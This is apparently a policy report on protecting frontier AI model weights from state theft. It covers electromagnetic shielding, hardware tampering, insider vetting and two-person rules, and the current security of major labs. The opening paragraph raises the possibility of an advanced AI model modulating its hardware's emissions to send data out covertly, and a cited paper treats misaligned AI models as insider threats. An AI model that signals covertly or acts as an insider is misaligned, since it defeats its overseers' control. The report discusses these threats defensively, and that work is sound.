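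The case for 100 dB is stronger if something inside is transmitting on purpose. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that an advanced AI model could vary its machine's emissions to send messages out, and a device hidden in a server could contain a radio. Such a signal can be much stronger than accidental leakage, and the receiver may be inside the fence. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) found that standards for ordinary data centres rarely recommend sufficient protection against emissions unless the site handles classified information.

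The 100 dB figure may also be too simple at low frequencies, where magnetic fields pass through metal more easily. ETS-Lindgren's *Series 81 RF Shielded Enclosures* (2012) describes a commercial enclosure that reaches 100 dB at most frequencies but reduces magnetic fields by only 56 dB at 10 kHz and 20 dB at 1 kHz. NSA's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994) requires power-line filters to provide 100 dB across the whole frequency range, and sets the requirements for the enclosure itself in a separate chart. A company ordering racks would have to specify the shielding it needs for each type of field, because "100 dB" alone could describe different products.

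### Rules for rooms and campuses of hundreds of megawatts

ICD 705 and the NSA specification call for different kinds of construction. In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design* explains that 100 dB of shielding requires metal on all six sides, shielded doors, and a filter or special fitting wherever a wire or pipe passes through. A typical ICD 705 wall has a layer of foil between sheets of plasterboard, and the screws holding the plasterboard pierce the foil.

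In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design, Part 2* compares measurements from two secure facilities, one with ICD 705 walls and one built to the NSA specification. The ICD 705 facility also had shielded doors and filters, but it blocked at least 55 dB less on average, so roughly 300,000 times as much power got through. Part of the gap is explained by that facility's windows and much lower shielding target. But it was measured before builders added the last layer of plasterboard, which would probably have weakened the shielding further.

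Thiergart and colleagues put the strongest shield around the racks, so the whole data hall doesn't have to meet the NSA specification. The rack doors also don't have to be soundproof, which matters because no door on the market combines the soundproofing of a SCIF with 100 dB of shielding.

Shielded racks are hard to cool and repair. Bell Labs had both problems with its shielded encryption machine in the 1940s. A rack of AI accelerators can draw more than 100 kilowatts, and its power cables and coolant pipes have to pass through the shield without carrying signals out. Technicians also have to open the rack for repairs, and a worn or dirty door seal can let signals escape.

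The number of racks makes all of this harder. A campus that draws 300 megawatts, at 150 kilowatts per rack including cooling, would have 2,000 racks. The NSA specification lists 13 combinations of field type and frequency, and requires tests in at least four places on each enclosure. Testing every rack would take about 100,000 measurements, plus extra ones around doors and joints. A manufacturer that doesn't assemble the enclosures on site may test one sample at its factory instead, but that wouldn't reveal a badly fitted pipe in the data centre.

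Other rules also assume a small facility. ICD 705 says electricity should enter a SCIF at a single point, while a large data centre usually has several supplies in case one fails. Pipes and cables that serve other areas need special approval to cross a SCIF, but a campus typically shares power and cooling among many halls. Thiergart and colleagues list how to separate these shared systems as an open question, and think ICD 705 may need an update and a supplement for AI data centres.

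Spies can compromise a building during construction. The government recommends that US companies use US citizens to build SCIFs, and suggests identity checks and random searches at the site. NSA's *Learning from the Enemy* describes an embassy office building that the United States began in Moscow in 1979, which was full of listening devices and which the US eventually rejected. A campus in the United States is easier to protect, but its owner has to control far more workers and deliveries than for a single room.

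### Who approves the building

In the government's system, an accrediting official approves the design before construction starts and later decides whether the finished room may hold secrets. A site security manager supervises the work and must report violations to that official within three business days. The TEMPEST specialist can consult classified information about foreign spies' capabilities.

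A private company building for itself has no government official to accredit it. The draft gives this role to the company's chief security officer or site security manager, so the same person may supervise and approve the project. That person may be under pressure to open on time and may not have access to the classified information. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center also warns that manufacturers' claims to meet SCIF standards "may not be accurate".

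An independent laboratory could easily check the shielding by putting a transmitter inside the enclosure and a receiver outside. The NSA specification rates an enclosure by its weakest measurement. It is much harder to confirm that no builder hid a device in the concrete, or that the company chose the right threats to defend against, and the laboratory would probably need government help to do so.

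### Tampering with hardware

Even a perfect building can't protect the weights from a device that arrives inside a server, and such a device can go unnoticed for years. According to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *GUNMAN Project found typewriter implants in U.S. Embassy in Moscow* (2024), the KGB hid electronics in 16 IBM typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow and the consulate in Leningrad, starting in 1976. The implants recorded everything staff typed and sent it by radio in short bursts. The NSA found them in 1984. Crypto Museum adds that the French had tipped off the Americans after finding a similar device in a teleprinter, and that the US shipped 11 tons of embassy equipment home for examination.

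Attackers have other opportunities during a product's life:

- **Design.** The CIA and German intelligence weakened Crypto AG's encryption devices this way. Comparing a device with its blueprint reveals nothing, because the weakness is in the blueprint.
- **Manufacture.** In September 2024, thousands of Hezbollah's pagers exploded in Lebanon. Israel had arranged for their production with explosives inside, and its prime minister later acknowledged approving the operation.
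- **Shipping.** NSA documents that Edward Snowden leaked describe staff intercepting network equipment on its way to foreign customers, adding implants and sending it on.
- **Maintenance.** A former Xerox engineer said that he helped the CIA hide a camera in the Soviet embassy's photocopier in Washington in the 1960s, and that a repairman collected the film during service visits.

There is no publicly confirmed case of a state secretly altering an advanced AI chip at the factory. In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had added tiny chips to server motherboards made by Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied the story, and nobody has publicly produced an altered board. In 2025 Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its H20 accelerator, and Nvidia denied there were any.

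Tampering with a chip would be especially damaging because the altered chip could bypass its own security features, including the tamper protection that SL5 requires. IAPS warns that attackers can also tamper with cables, cooling and power systems. It considers Chinese-made components especially risky, and notes that AI data centres currently depend on some of them.

### What inspecting a sample can find

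A company can't take every chip apart, so it may inspect a random sample. If a fraction *p* of a large shipment is altered and the company inspects *n* chips, then

chance of finding at least one altered chip = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1 chip in 10,000 is altered, inspecting 1,000 chips gives about a 10% chance of finding an altered one (1 − 0.9999^1,000). The company would have to inspect about 30,000 chips for a 95% chance.

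| Altered chips | Chance of finding one among 1,000 inspected | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Over 99.9% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | About 30,000 |

These figures assume that the inspection always detects an altered chip. If it misses half of the altered chips, the company has to inspect about twice as many chips. If the inspection destroys the chip, 30,000 inspections would cost $900 million in hardware alone, at an illustrative price of $30,000 per chip.

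Sampling works much better for problems that affect every chip or a whole batch. The draft's acceptance tests for accelerators use it mainly to find such problems, because a design flaw in the security features would show up in any chip. Sampling also forces attackers to be selective, since altering hundreds of chips risks discovery.

The same arithmetic can favour a defender who assigns chips at random. Suppose an attacker has altered 10 chips in a delivery of 100,000, and the Weight Enclave needs only 1,000 of them. The chance that it receives any altered chips is about 10%. Random assignment helps less when a training cluster uses most of the delivery, or when an attacker can tamper with the chips after the company has assigned them.

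### Other checks on hardware

Some tests are cheap enough to run on every machine. The draft mentions X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests, both before first use and periodically afterwards. An X-ray can reveal an extra part on a circuit board, and NSA technicians used one to find the first typewriter implant. But an X-ray may miss a change that looks like a normal component. Reuters reported that Hezbollah ran its new pagers through airport scanners and found nothing suspicious.

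Finding changes inside a chip requires much more detailed images. In 2023, researchers at Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy photographed four chips with an electron microscope and compared the images with the design files. They found 37 of 40 deliberate differences, and the three they missed were all in the chip with the smallest features, at 28 nanometres. Current AI accelerators have far smaller features and many more transistors. The method also destroys the chip, and a buyer would need the manufacturer's confidential design to make the comparison.

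Buying from several suppliers helps with secrecy only if an attacker has to defeat all of them. Suppose each of two suppliers has a 10% chance of being compromised, independently of the other. If data passes through both suppliers' encryptors in turn, the chance that both are compromised is 1%. But if a company runs copies of its model on accelerators from both, the chance that at least one copy is exposed rises to 19%. The risks from different brands may not be independent, because Nvidia, AMD and Google all rely on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for their leading chips. The Foundation for American Innovation also says that buyers have little leverage over security because few companies supply AI hardware.

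The US government has a Trusted Foundry programme of vetted chip suppliers, but private companies can use it only when they work on government contracts. Thiergart and colleagues think the programme could supply some components if the government cooperates. The best candidates are probably simple, critical parts, such as the chip that limits outgoing data, because a company could also design these itself and have them checked thoroughly.

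A company can also make an implant less useful by restricting its ability to send data out. The KGB's typewriter implants needed a radio link to a listening post, which a shielded rack would block, and the Weight Enclave's output limit would slow an implant that used the network instead. These measures do much less against sabotage, because a timer can set off an implant that corrupts a training run or shuts down a server.

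## Vetting and supervising the people with access

Shielded walls and inspected chips do little to stop an employee who already has access. RAND's experts disagreed about many kinds of attack, but they generally agreed that insiders are a serious risk. Much of that risk comes from honest people who make mistakes. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that AI models can be insiders too. People who work for a foreign state, knowingly or not, are harder to guard against.

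### How states recruit insiders

Money is the simplest motive for spying, but some spies have political motives. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, said he did it only for the money. Ana Montes spied for Cuba for well over a decade while working in US intelligence because she opposed American policy in Central America.

RAND points out that recruiters seldom have to ask an employee to help a foreign power. They can hide who they work for and tailor their story to the employee's beliefs. They may tell someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast that a leak would slow it down, or tell someone who thinks the company is too secretive that the public deserves to know. Employees may also be tempted to take secrets to a rival company. In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of taking confidential files about its Grok chatbot before he left for OpenAI.

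A recruiter can begin by asking an employee for one harmless-looking file as a favour, then threaten to expose him unless he supplies more. States can also threaten relatives, as Russia allegedly did to make Ukrainian intelligence officers spy for it. A loyal employee with family in such a state may still give in.

A state can also train people before they apply for a job. This takes years, but AI companies look for similar qualifications, so one trained candidate could suit several of them. The Soviet Union recruited Kim Philby before he joined British intelligence. RAND's example from the technology industry, the Motorola engineer Hanjuan Jin, is less clear, because in 2012 a US court convicted her of stealing trade secrets but acquitted her of economic espionage.

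Finally, a state can pressure the company instead of its staff. For example, an investor with ties to a foreign government might ask for a seat on the board or recommend a contractor. Checks on employees don't help if management approves the access, so RAND's SL4 benchmark requires vetting investors and others with influence.

### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented insider theft at an AI company took place at Google. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. According to the indictment, he pasted the material into a note-taking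 program on his work laptop and saved it as PDF files, which helped him avoid detection. The charges did not concern model weights.

Within weeks of the first uploads, Ding was discussing becoming chief technology officer at Rongshu, a young Chinese company. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, and that November he presented it in Beijing at an event run by MiraclePlus, a start-up incubator. He did not tell Google about either company. While he was in China, an intern used his identity card to make it look as though he was at the office, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

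Google noticed another upload in December 2023. According to the indictment, Ding told an investigator that he had uploaded the files to keep a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted them. Google found the earlier uploads only after he had resigned and it had learned of the Beijing presentation.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. The recommended range was zero to six months (NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*).

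Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*), and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts (AP's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer*, 2026). In October the US State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related companies. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan (The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*).

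The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his August ruling, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Yet it continued for about a year at a company with a large, experienced security team. A trained agent would probably make fewer mistakes. An output limit would not have helped, because 2,000 pages of text is only a few megabytes. The defence also argued that many other employees and contractors could open the same documents (Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026)). The argument failed in court, but wide access makes theft more likely.

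### North Korean applicants

Unlike Ding, who worked under his own name, North Korean IT workers apply for jobs under other people's names. In June 2025, US prosecutors said that such workers had obtained remote jobs at more than 100 American companies. Accomplices in the United States kept the workers' company laptops at home, in "laptop farms", so that the workers could log in from overseas and appear to be in the country. An Arizona woman who ran a laptop farm for workers at more than 300 companies was sentenced to eight and a half years in July 2025.

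KnowBe4, which trains other companies' staff in security, hired a North Korean worker in 2024. He passed four video interviews and a background check with a stolen American identity and an altered photograph. He began loading malicious software as soon as his laptop arrived, and the company cut off his access the same day. Amazon's security chief said in December 2025 that Amazon had blocked more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants since April 2024. AI makes the deception easier. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers were using its Claude models to pass technical interviews and then do the work.

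These workers mainly aim to earn wages for the North Korean government, though some also steal data. In one of the cases announced in June 2025, someone abroad gained access to export-controlled files at a California defence contractor that develops AI equipment. An SL5 site would block the usual method of working remotely through a laptop farm, because workers would have to enter a protected room in person, but it wouldn't stop an applicant with a real identity and qualifications whom a state had recruited at university.

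### Five tiers of staff

US agencies decide how deeply to investigate someone by how much damage they could do in the job, as the government's *PV Basics Fact Sheet* explains. Thiergart and colleagues apply the same principle in the SL5 draft. A company assigns every position one of five Sensitivity Levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of the weights. The levels in between depend on how much access the position gives to protected models and critical infrastructure, and a separate framework document sets the exact boundaries.

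| Level | Checks and monitoring | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Background disclosure, periodic criminal-record checks and account audits; SenL-1 staff repeat the screening every 18 months | Confidentiality agreement and acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Closer monitoring and more frequent screening | Also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the employee and with references | Also give notice of travel and accept dual authorisation |
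| SenL-5 | Intensive monitoring of activity on restricted systems; screening every 13 months | Also follow special rules for custodians and accept restrictions after leaving |

Staff at every level fill in a "Private SF-86", modeled on the form that applicants for a US security clearance use to list their past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts and debts. These forms help a company spot people under pressure, but they would be just as useful to a foreign intelligence service looking for people to recruit. In 2015 the US government's personnel office disclosed that hackers, whom RAND links to China, had used a password taken from a subcontractor to steal millions of SF-86s. A company that collects similar forms from all its staff creates another set of records that a foreign state would want to steal.

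Screening at fixed intervals can also miss a theft. Ding's uploads lasted about a year, so they could have started and finished between two screenings even at SenL-5. The draft therefore also calls for a new screening whenever monitoring turns up a warning sign. The US government has gone further and enrolled its entire national security workforce in continuous vetting, according to the *PV Admin Transition Report* (2025).

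Ding would have broken the SenL-3 rules on foreign contacts and second jobs, but those rules rely on people to report themselves. They mainly let a company act on an undeclared foreign job without first proving theft. Google could have found out about Ding's job from a public presentation.

Thiergart and colleagues don't specify the restrictions on former custodians. California, where many AI companies are based, bans nearly all noncompete agreements, so a company there generally can't keep former custodians from working for a rival. It can still require them to keep information confidential, and it can replace any keys they knew.

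The tiers also conflict with the layout of the site. Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and every office with access to the SL5 Network must be in a Red Zone. If 500 researchers use the network, the company must either clear them all to SenL-5, the highest level, which makes the most trusted group very large, or have SenL-5 staff escort them all day, which takes up much of that staff's time.

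### Two people for every sensitive act

Under dual authorisation, a computer carries out a sensitive command only after two authorised people approve it. The SL5 draft applies this to operations on the weights and their encryption keys, and one of the two people must be a SenL-5 custodian. A separate two-person rule requires at least two authorised people to be in a Red Zone whenever anyone is there, so that nobody is alone with the machines.

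A company can enforce dual authorisation with mathematics. Suppose *K* is the key that decrypts the weights. The company generates a random number *R* of the same length, gives *R* to one custodian, and gives the other

*S* = *K* XOR *R*

where XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. Neither *R* nor *S* alone reveals anything about *K*, but *S* XOR *R* gives *K* back. One custodian therefore can't decrypt the weights even with full control of a server, unless he catches the key after the two have combined their parts.

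Both rules depend on the second person paying attention. Someone who approves 50 requests a day may stop reading them, and a guard watching an engineer may not know which commands are dangerous. The underlying NIST control suggests rotating the people involved to make collusion harder.

### Why headcount matters as much as the two-person rule

A two-person rule fails if two people with access are working for the attacker, and this becomes more likely as the group grows. If each of *n* people has an independent chance *p* of being compromised, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, the same formula as for altered chips. For two people it is

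chance of at least two = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* − *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1)

The table uses *p* = 1%. This is only an illustration, because nobody knows the true figure.

| People with access | At least one compromised | At least two | At least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 39% | 9% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 63% | 26% | 8% |
| 500 | 99% | 96% | 88% |

With 20 people, requiring two of them to act together cuts the risk from 18% to 1.7%. With 500 people, the same rule cuts it only from 99% to 96%, and a three-person rule cuts it only to 88%.

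Cutting the number of people with access from 500 to 50 lowers the chance that two are compromised to 9%. Vetting that made each of the 500 ten times less likely to be compromised would have the same effect. The cut is easier to verify, because a company can count the people with access but has almost no way to tell whether its vetting has become ten times better.

Two compromised people still have to find each other and end up on the same task. If the company picks pairs at random from the 500, an insider has about a 1% chance of getting a compromised partner each time. An insider who waits through 100 tasks has about a 60% chance of getting one at least once. If both work for the same state, their handlers can tell them when they have been paired.

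The assumption of independence is probably too optimistic. A state that needs two insiders will try to recruit two, and it can choose people who work together. Colleagues may share a grievance, or one recruit may bring in a friend. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a scandal that raises each person's risk of being compromised from 1% to 20%. The chance of at least two compromised people among 20 then rises from 1.7% to about 6%. A hacker who takes over the login system can also impersonate two people, so each approval should require a physical security key.

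Limiting access to a small group also makes each member a more valuable target, and a state can concentrate on those few people. RAND's SL5 benchmark therefore includes personal protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material.

### How restricted interfaces change the numbers

RAND's experts disagree about cutting access to the low tens of people, partly over what "access" means. If everyone with access can copy the weights, the figures above are a strong reason to keep the group small. But if most researchers work through restricted interfaces, those figures apply only to the few who can still copy the weights (at most 20 in RAND's SL3 benchmark).

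A quota limits how much a compromised researcher can take. At RAND's suggested 1 GB a month, six researchers would have to work together to remove the effective 62 GB of a 1 TB model within a year. If 50 researchers each have an independent 1% chance of being compromised, the chance of at least six being compromised is about 1 in 90,000.

This works only if the interface is secure. The people who maintain it, sign its programs or run the key service could get around the quotas, so they belong in the small group even if they never work with the weights directly. A company that counts only its researchers could easily overlook them.

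### What a private company can't check

The SL5 draft describes its tiers as the strongest feasible private substitute for government clearances, but even they may not be enough against a leading state.

A private employer can't search intelligence files for an applicant's foreign contacts or ask an allied government about him. It also has less power to get honest answers, because lying on the SF-86, the government's security clearance questionnaire, is a crime, while an applicant who lies on a private version usually risks only the job. US law bars most private employers from using lie detectors and restricts their questions about health. Companies with laboratories in Europe face stronger legal limits on monitoring their staff there.

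Screening for something rare also flags many innocent people. Suppose five of 500 employees are compromised, and a check detects 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag four compromised employees and about 25 innocent ones. A private company would have few legal ways to tell them apart.

Mistakes of this kind would probably fall most heavily on foreign-born staff, who have more foreign relatives and travel to declare. They are a large part of the workforce. MacroPolo, an American think tank, found that 38% of leading AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than had taken it in the United States. US employers generally can't reject people because of their national origin, and they can require citizenship only in limited cases, such as when a law or government contract demands it. A citizenship requirement also wouldn't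 exclude spies like Hanssen and Montes, who were both American citizens.

### Government clearances

The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* contains a working version of the standard's screening rule, with two options under development. A company could use the private tiers, ideally with information from the government, or enter a formal partnership in which the government investigates staff and decides whom to clear. The Task Force expects the partnership to give the strongest assurance but says it may need new legal authority.

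The main argument for clearances is that the government has information employers lack. Its investigators can search records that no employer can see, and may know that a foreign service has approached a particular employee. Cleared staff can also receive classified warnings about current threats. RAND's SL5 benchmark already requires protection equivalent to that of the government's most sensitive intelligence, and such protection normally includes cleared staff. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme that would cover personnel security, hardware, software and buildings.

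Requiring clearances would make hiring harder. They are generally open only to US citizens, an investigation can take many months, and strong candidates might go to a competitor that doesn't require them. Clearances also fail sometimes. Hanssen and Montes both spied for years while holding them.

The effect on dissent is harder to measure. An employee whose job depends on a clearance may hesitate to criticise the government that can withdraw it, and US courts rarely review the merits of a withdrawal. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the suspension of clearances held by staff at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company, because it employed Chris Krebs, a former official who had contradicted Trump's claims about the 2020 election. AI companies also depend on employees willing to report dangers. In 2024 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for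 the right to warn the public about AI risks. A clearance system could make such warnings rarer unless it protected the people who gave them.

The government also has a milder form of vetting for people in "public trust" positions, which carry serious responsibility but don't require access to classified information, according to a RAND study of federal vetting. Similar vetting for AI staff might draw on some government records without classifying the weights, though it could raise the same problems over citizenship and dissent.

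The burden of any such system depends on how many people it covers. If 20 custodians need clearances, a company can probably find enough citizens willing to hold them, and other researchers can keep working through restricted interfaces. But if everyone who enters a Red Zone needs a clearance, the company may have to replace a large part of its research staff.

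## How AI companies protect weights today

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level for stopping criminal groups and insiders. Reuters couldn't confirm their account, according to its story in Daily Sabah. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, as saying that the two companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". Rosen now heads research at the think tank IAPS, according to World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*.

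A company at SL3 is exposed both to the rare billion-dollar operation and to OC4 operations, and leading states can run hundreds of the latter. China would therefore have a good chance of stealing a model even if that model weren't among its few top targets.

Accounts of the Financial Times report don't say who made the assessments or whether anyone tested a real system by attacking it. If the assessors only compared the companies' measures with RAND's 2024 list, the rating may be too high, because criminals now have AI tools that RAND's experts didn't allow for. The evidence is better for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Anthropic had already written in August that its protections weren't sufficient against states, while the claim about OpenAI depends on the two unnamed sources and Rosen.

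Neither company disputed the rating in the replies that Protothema reports. Anthropic said that defending against states needs more investment and cooperation between industry and government. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

Four days before the report, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic wanted the time to better protect its weights and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision.

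Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters to train and run its most sensitive models, and plans to move more of its research into similar environments. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to security, alignment and related work, and is now moving more than 100 others. It is also replacing outside suppliers' software with its own software, partly written by Claude. A spokesperson told the Financial Times that the company had put strict limits on the computers that staff use for development, according to Ynet.

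Two of these steps go beyond SL3. RAND's SL4 benchmark calls for physically separate setups, and SL5 calls for software from inside the company or an extremely reliable source. But "highly restricted" could describe anything from tighter passwords to a network with no outside connection. Anthropic's new code could also contain new flaws, so the replacement helps most where it removes code the company never needed.

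Anthropic also said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Without a breakdown by severity, it is hard to judge from this number how easily someone could have reached the weights. Amodei described the number as typical of what AI tools are finding across the industry. If he is right, a company that hasn't made a similar search probably still has thousands of such flaws.

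Outsiders can't verify the delay, because nobody else saw the original schedule. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, makes this point but accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something. The company had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock-market filing of 26 October, giving protection against weight theft as the reason. A false statement in that filing could have legal consequences. Anthropic still released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, so the delay does not by itself protect the weights it already has in service.

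### The attackers Anthropic plans for

Anthropic has published more about its weight security than the other large developers have. Its Responsible Scaling Policy ties a model's safeguards to its capabilities, and since May 2025 its strongest models have needed safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Despite the similar name, ASL-3 isn't the same as RAND's SL3.

The security half of ASL-3 aims to make models "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". In its May 2025 report on these safeguards, Anthropic said they were meant to protect against criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, basic insiders and untargeted attacks by state-sponsored groups, but not against sophisticated insiders or states that target the company.

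The exclusion of sophisticated insiders is broad. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report defines them as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. An ordinary engineer who can request access therefore counts as sophisticated, regardless of skill. These insiders are the people best placed to steal the weights, and RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop them. The report also excludes about ten non-state groups with the resources or backing of a state.

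Anthropic's ASL-3 protections can therefore work fully as intended while the company remains below SL3, which is consistent with the reported rating. Some of its controls make theft harder for the insiders whom ASL-3 excludes from its scope, but Anthropic doesn't promise that those controls would stop them.

The current version of Anthropic's policy, version 3, no longer lists controls for each level. Anthropic found the earlier lists too rigid and kept the general aims. A fixed list can go out of date, but an outsider can check whether a company has a particular control much more easily than whether its weights are "highly protected".

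### Anthropic's controls

Anthropic said in 2025 that it had added more than 100 controls for ASL-3. Its February 2026 report describes ten. The most unusual is a limit on how fast data can leave the environments that hold the weights. In 2025, Anthropic called this limit preliminary and hoped eventually to set it low enough that even a thief with deep access to its systems would have great difficulty extracting the weights before being detected. It added that it might one day have to move the weights to air-gapped networks.

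By February 2026 the company claimed only that the limits made a large theft slower and easier to detect. It hasn't published the permitted rate, so nobody outside the company can calculate how long a theft would take. The limits apply at the network level, whereas RAND wants hardware to enforce them from SL4 up.

Anyone who wants access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. Requiring a second person's approval is close to the SL5 draft's dual-authorisation rule, although the draft also requires one of the two people to be a specially vetted custodian.

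Anthropic also blocks any program it hasn't approved, but it describes this as a control on employees' devices. The SL5 draft applies its list of approved programs to the machines in the Weight Enclave. Blocking malicious software on a laptop may stop the first step of a theft, but it doesn't help against an intruder who has already reached a server.

Most of the remaining controls make stolen passwords less useful. Only approved company devices can log in to systems that hold the weights, and users with special privileges must log in again every hour. The systems also reject sensitive commands from unapproved networks. Anthropic separates its networks by sensitivity, stops staff from writing weights to storage outside its control, and monitors activity centrally.

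In May 2025, 5.2% of Anthropic's staff worked on security, just above the 5% in RAND's SL3 benchmark, but Anthropic's count includes "security-adjacent" roles that RAND might leave out.

Copies on other companies' machines are another difficulty. The February report lists Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services among the places where customers can use Claude. The published controls mainly restrict Anthropic's own staff and devices, so they don't show how well Anthropic could stop a cloud company's technician with physical access to a server, even though its threat model includes corporate espionage and Google sells a competing model.

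### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic repeated in August 2026 that its protections didn't cover targeted attacks by states, and added that no frontier developer met that standard. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's reading of the company's report, summarises three reasons why protecting weights is getting harder. New computing capacity comes from suppliers with uneven security, AI improves attacks faster than companies improve their defences, and theft becomes more attractive as developers close other routes to their models' abilities.

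Stricter checks on customers and better defences against distillation make it harder to misuse a model or copy its abilities without its weights. A state that used to get enough from a paid account may then decide that stealing the weights is worth the effort, so a company that adds these protections also needs stronger weight security.

The public version lists ten controls but blacks out caveats on six of them, without identifying which six. A reader who sees "network segmentation" on the list therefore can't tell whether it covers every copy of the weights or has a large exception, though keeping a known weakness secret is sensible while the company fixes it.

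### OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework plays a similar role to Anthropic's policy. The April 2025 version requires stronger security once a model reaches "High" capability in a dangerous field such as biology or hacking. It lists general measures, including layered defences, minimal access and independent audits, but doesn't map them to a RAND level. OpenAI hadn't yet written a security standard for "Critical" capability, and promised to halt further development of such a model until it had.

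The most specific account of OpenAI's controls is a June 2024 post, *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*. OpenAI required more than one person to approve access to storage with sensitive weights, and its research network could connect only to approved internet addresses. This restriction stops an intruder from sending weights straight to their own server. It doesn't limit how much data goes to an approved address, so an intruder who can use an account at an approved storage service may still get the weights out.

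A year later the Financial Times, citing people at OpenAI, reported further that the company kept much of its technology on systems with no internet connection and used fingerprint scanners on some rooms. It also divided staff into "tents", so that only people inside a project could discuss it. During the development of o1, code-named Strawberry, employees had to check that a colleague belonged to the Strawberry tent before talking about the model in a shared office. Tenting mostly protects research ideas, but it also reduces the number of insiders an attacker could usefully try to recruit.

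According to Babel, OpenAI began introducing the stricter rules in the summer of 2024 and sped them up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which offline storage can't prevent. OpenAI also can't keep every copy of its weights offline, because it sells its models over the internet.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind is unusual in using RAND's levels in its own policy. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. It recommends SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for models that could fully automate it.

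Google's recommended levels are lower than the SL5 Task Force would want. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft for a company close to automating its research, the case for which Google recommends SL4. Google recommends these levels for the whole field, and argues that strict security at one developer achieves little if others leave equally capable models poorly protected. It hasn't announced that its own systems have reached a particular level.

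Google has a long record of securing its own servers. It has described an internal system, Binary Authorization for Borg, that checks whether engineers have reviewed a program before the program can run in production. This is closer to the SL5 draft's rule than a control on laptops is, but Google describes it mainly as a protection for users' data. The system didn't stop Linwei Ding, because he copied documents that his job allowed him to read.

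Meta long gave away the weights of its main models, so it had less reason to guard them after release. In its February 2025 framework, Meta says it would restrict a "High" risk model to a core research team and protect it from theft. If a model poses "Critical" risk, Meta promises to stop development and to add protections as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. The commercial condition lets Meta cite cost as a reason for weak security on its most dangerous models. These promises matter more now because Meta kept the weights of Muse Spark private when it launched the model in April 2026.

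xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, wrote in August 2025 that its security was sufficient to keep a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. That is roughly the outside-attacker half of SL3. The company gave few details that would let anyone test the claim.

### Chinese developers

Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their strongest models, so a thief gains nothing by stealing those weights after release. Before release, a stolen copy could help a competitor, and a saboteur could plant a flaw that every later user would download. Some Chinese models, including several from Alibaba and ByteDance, remain closed.

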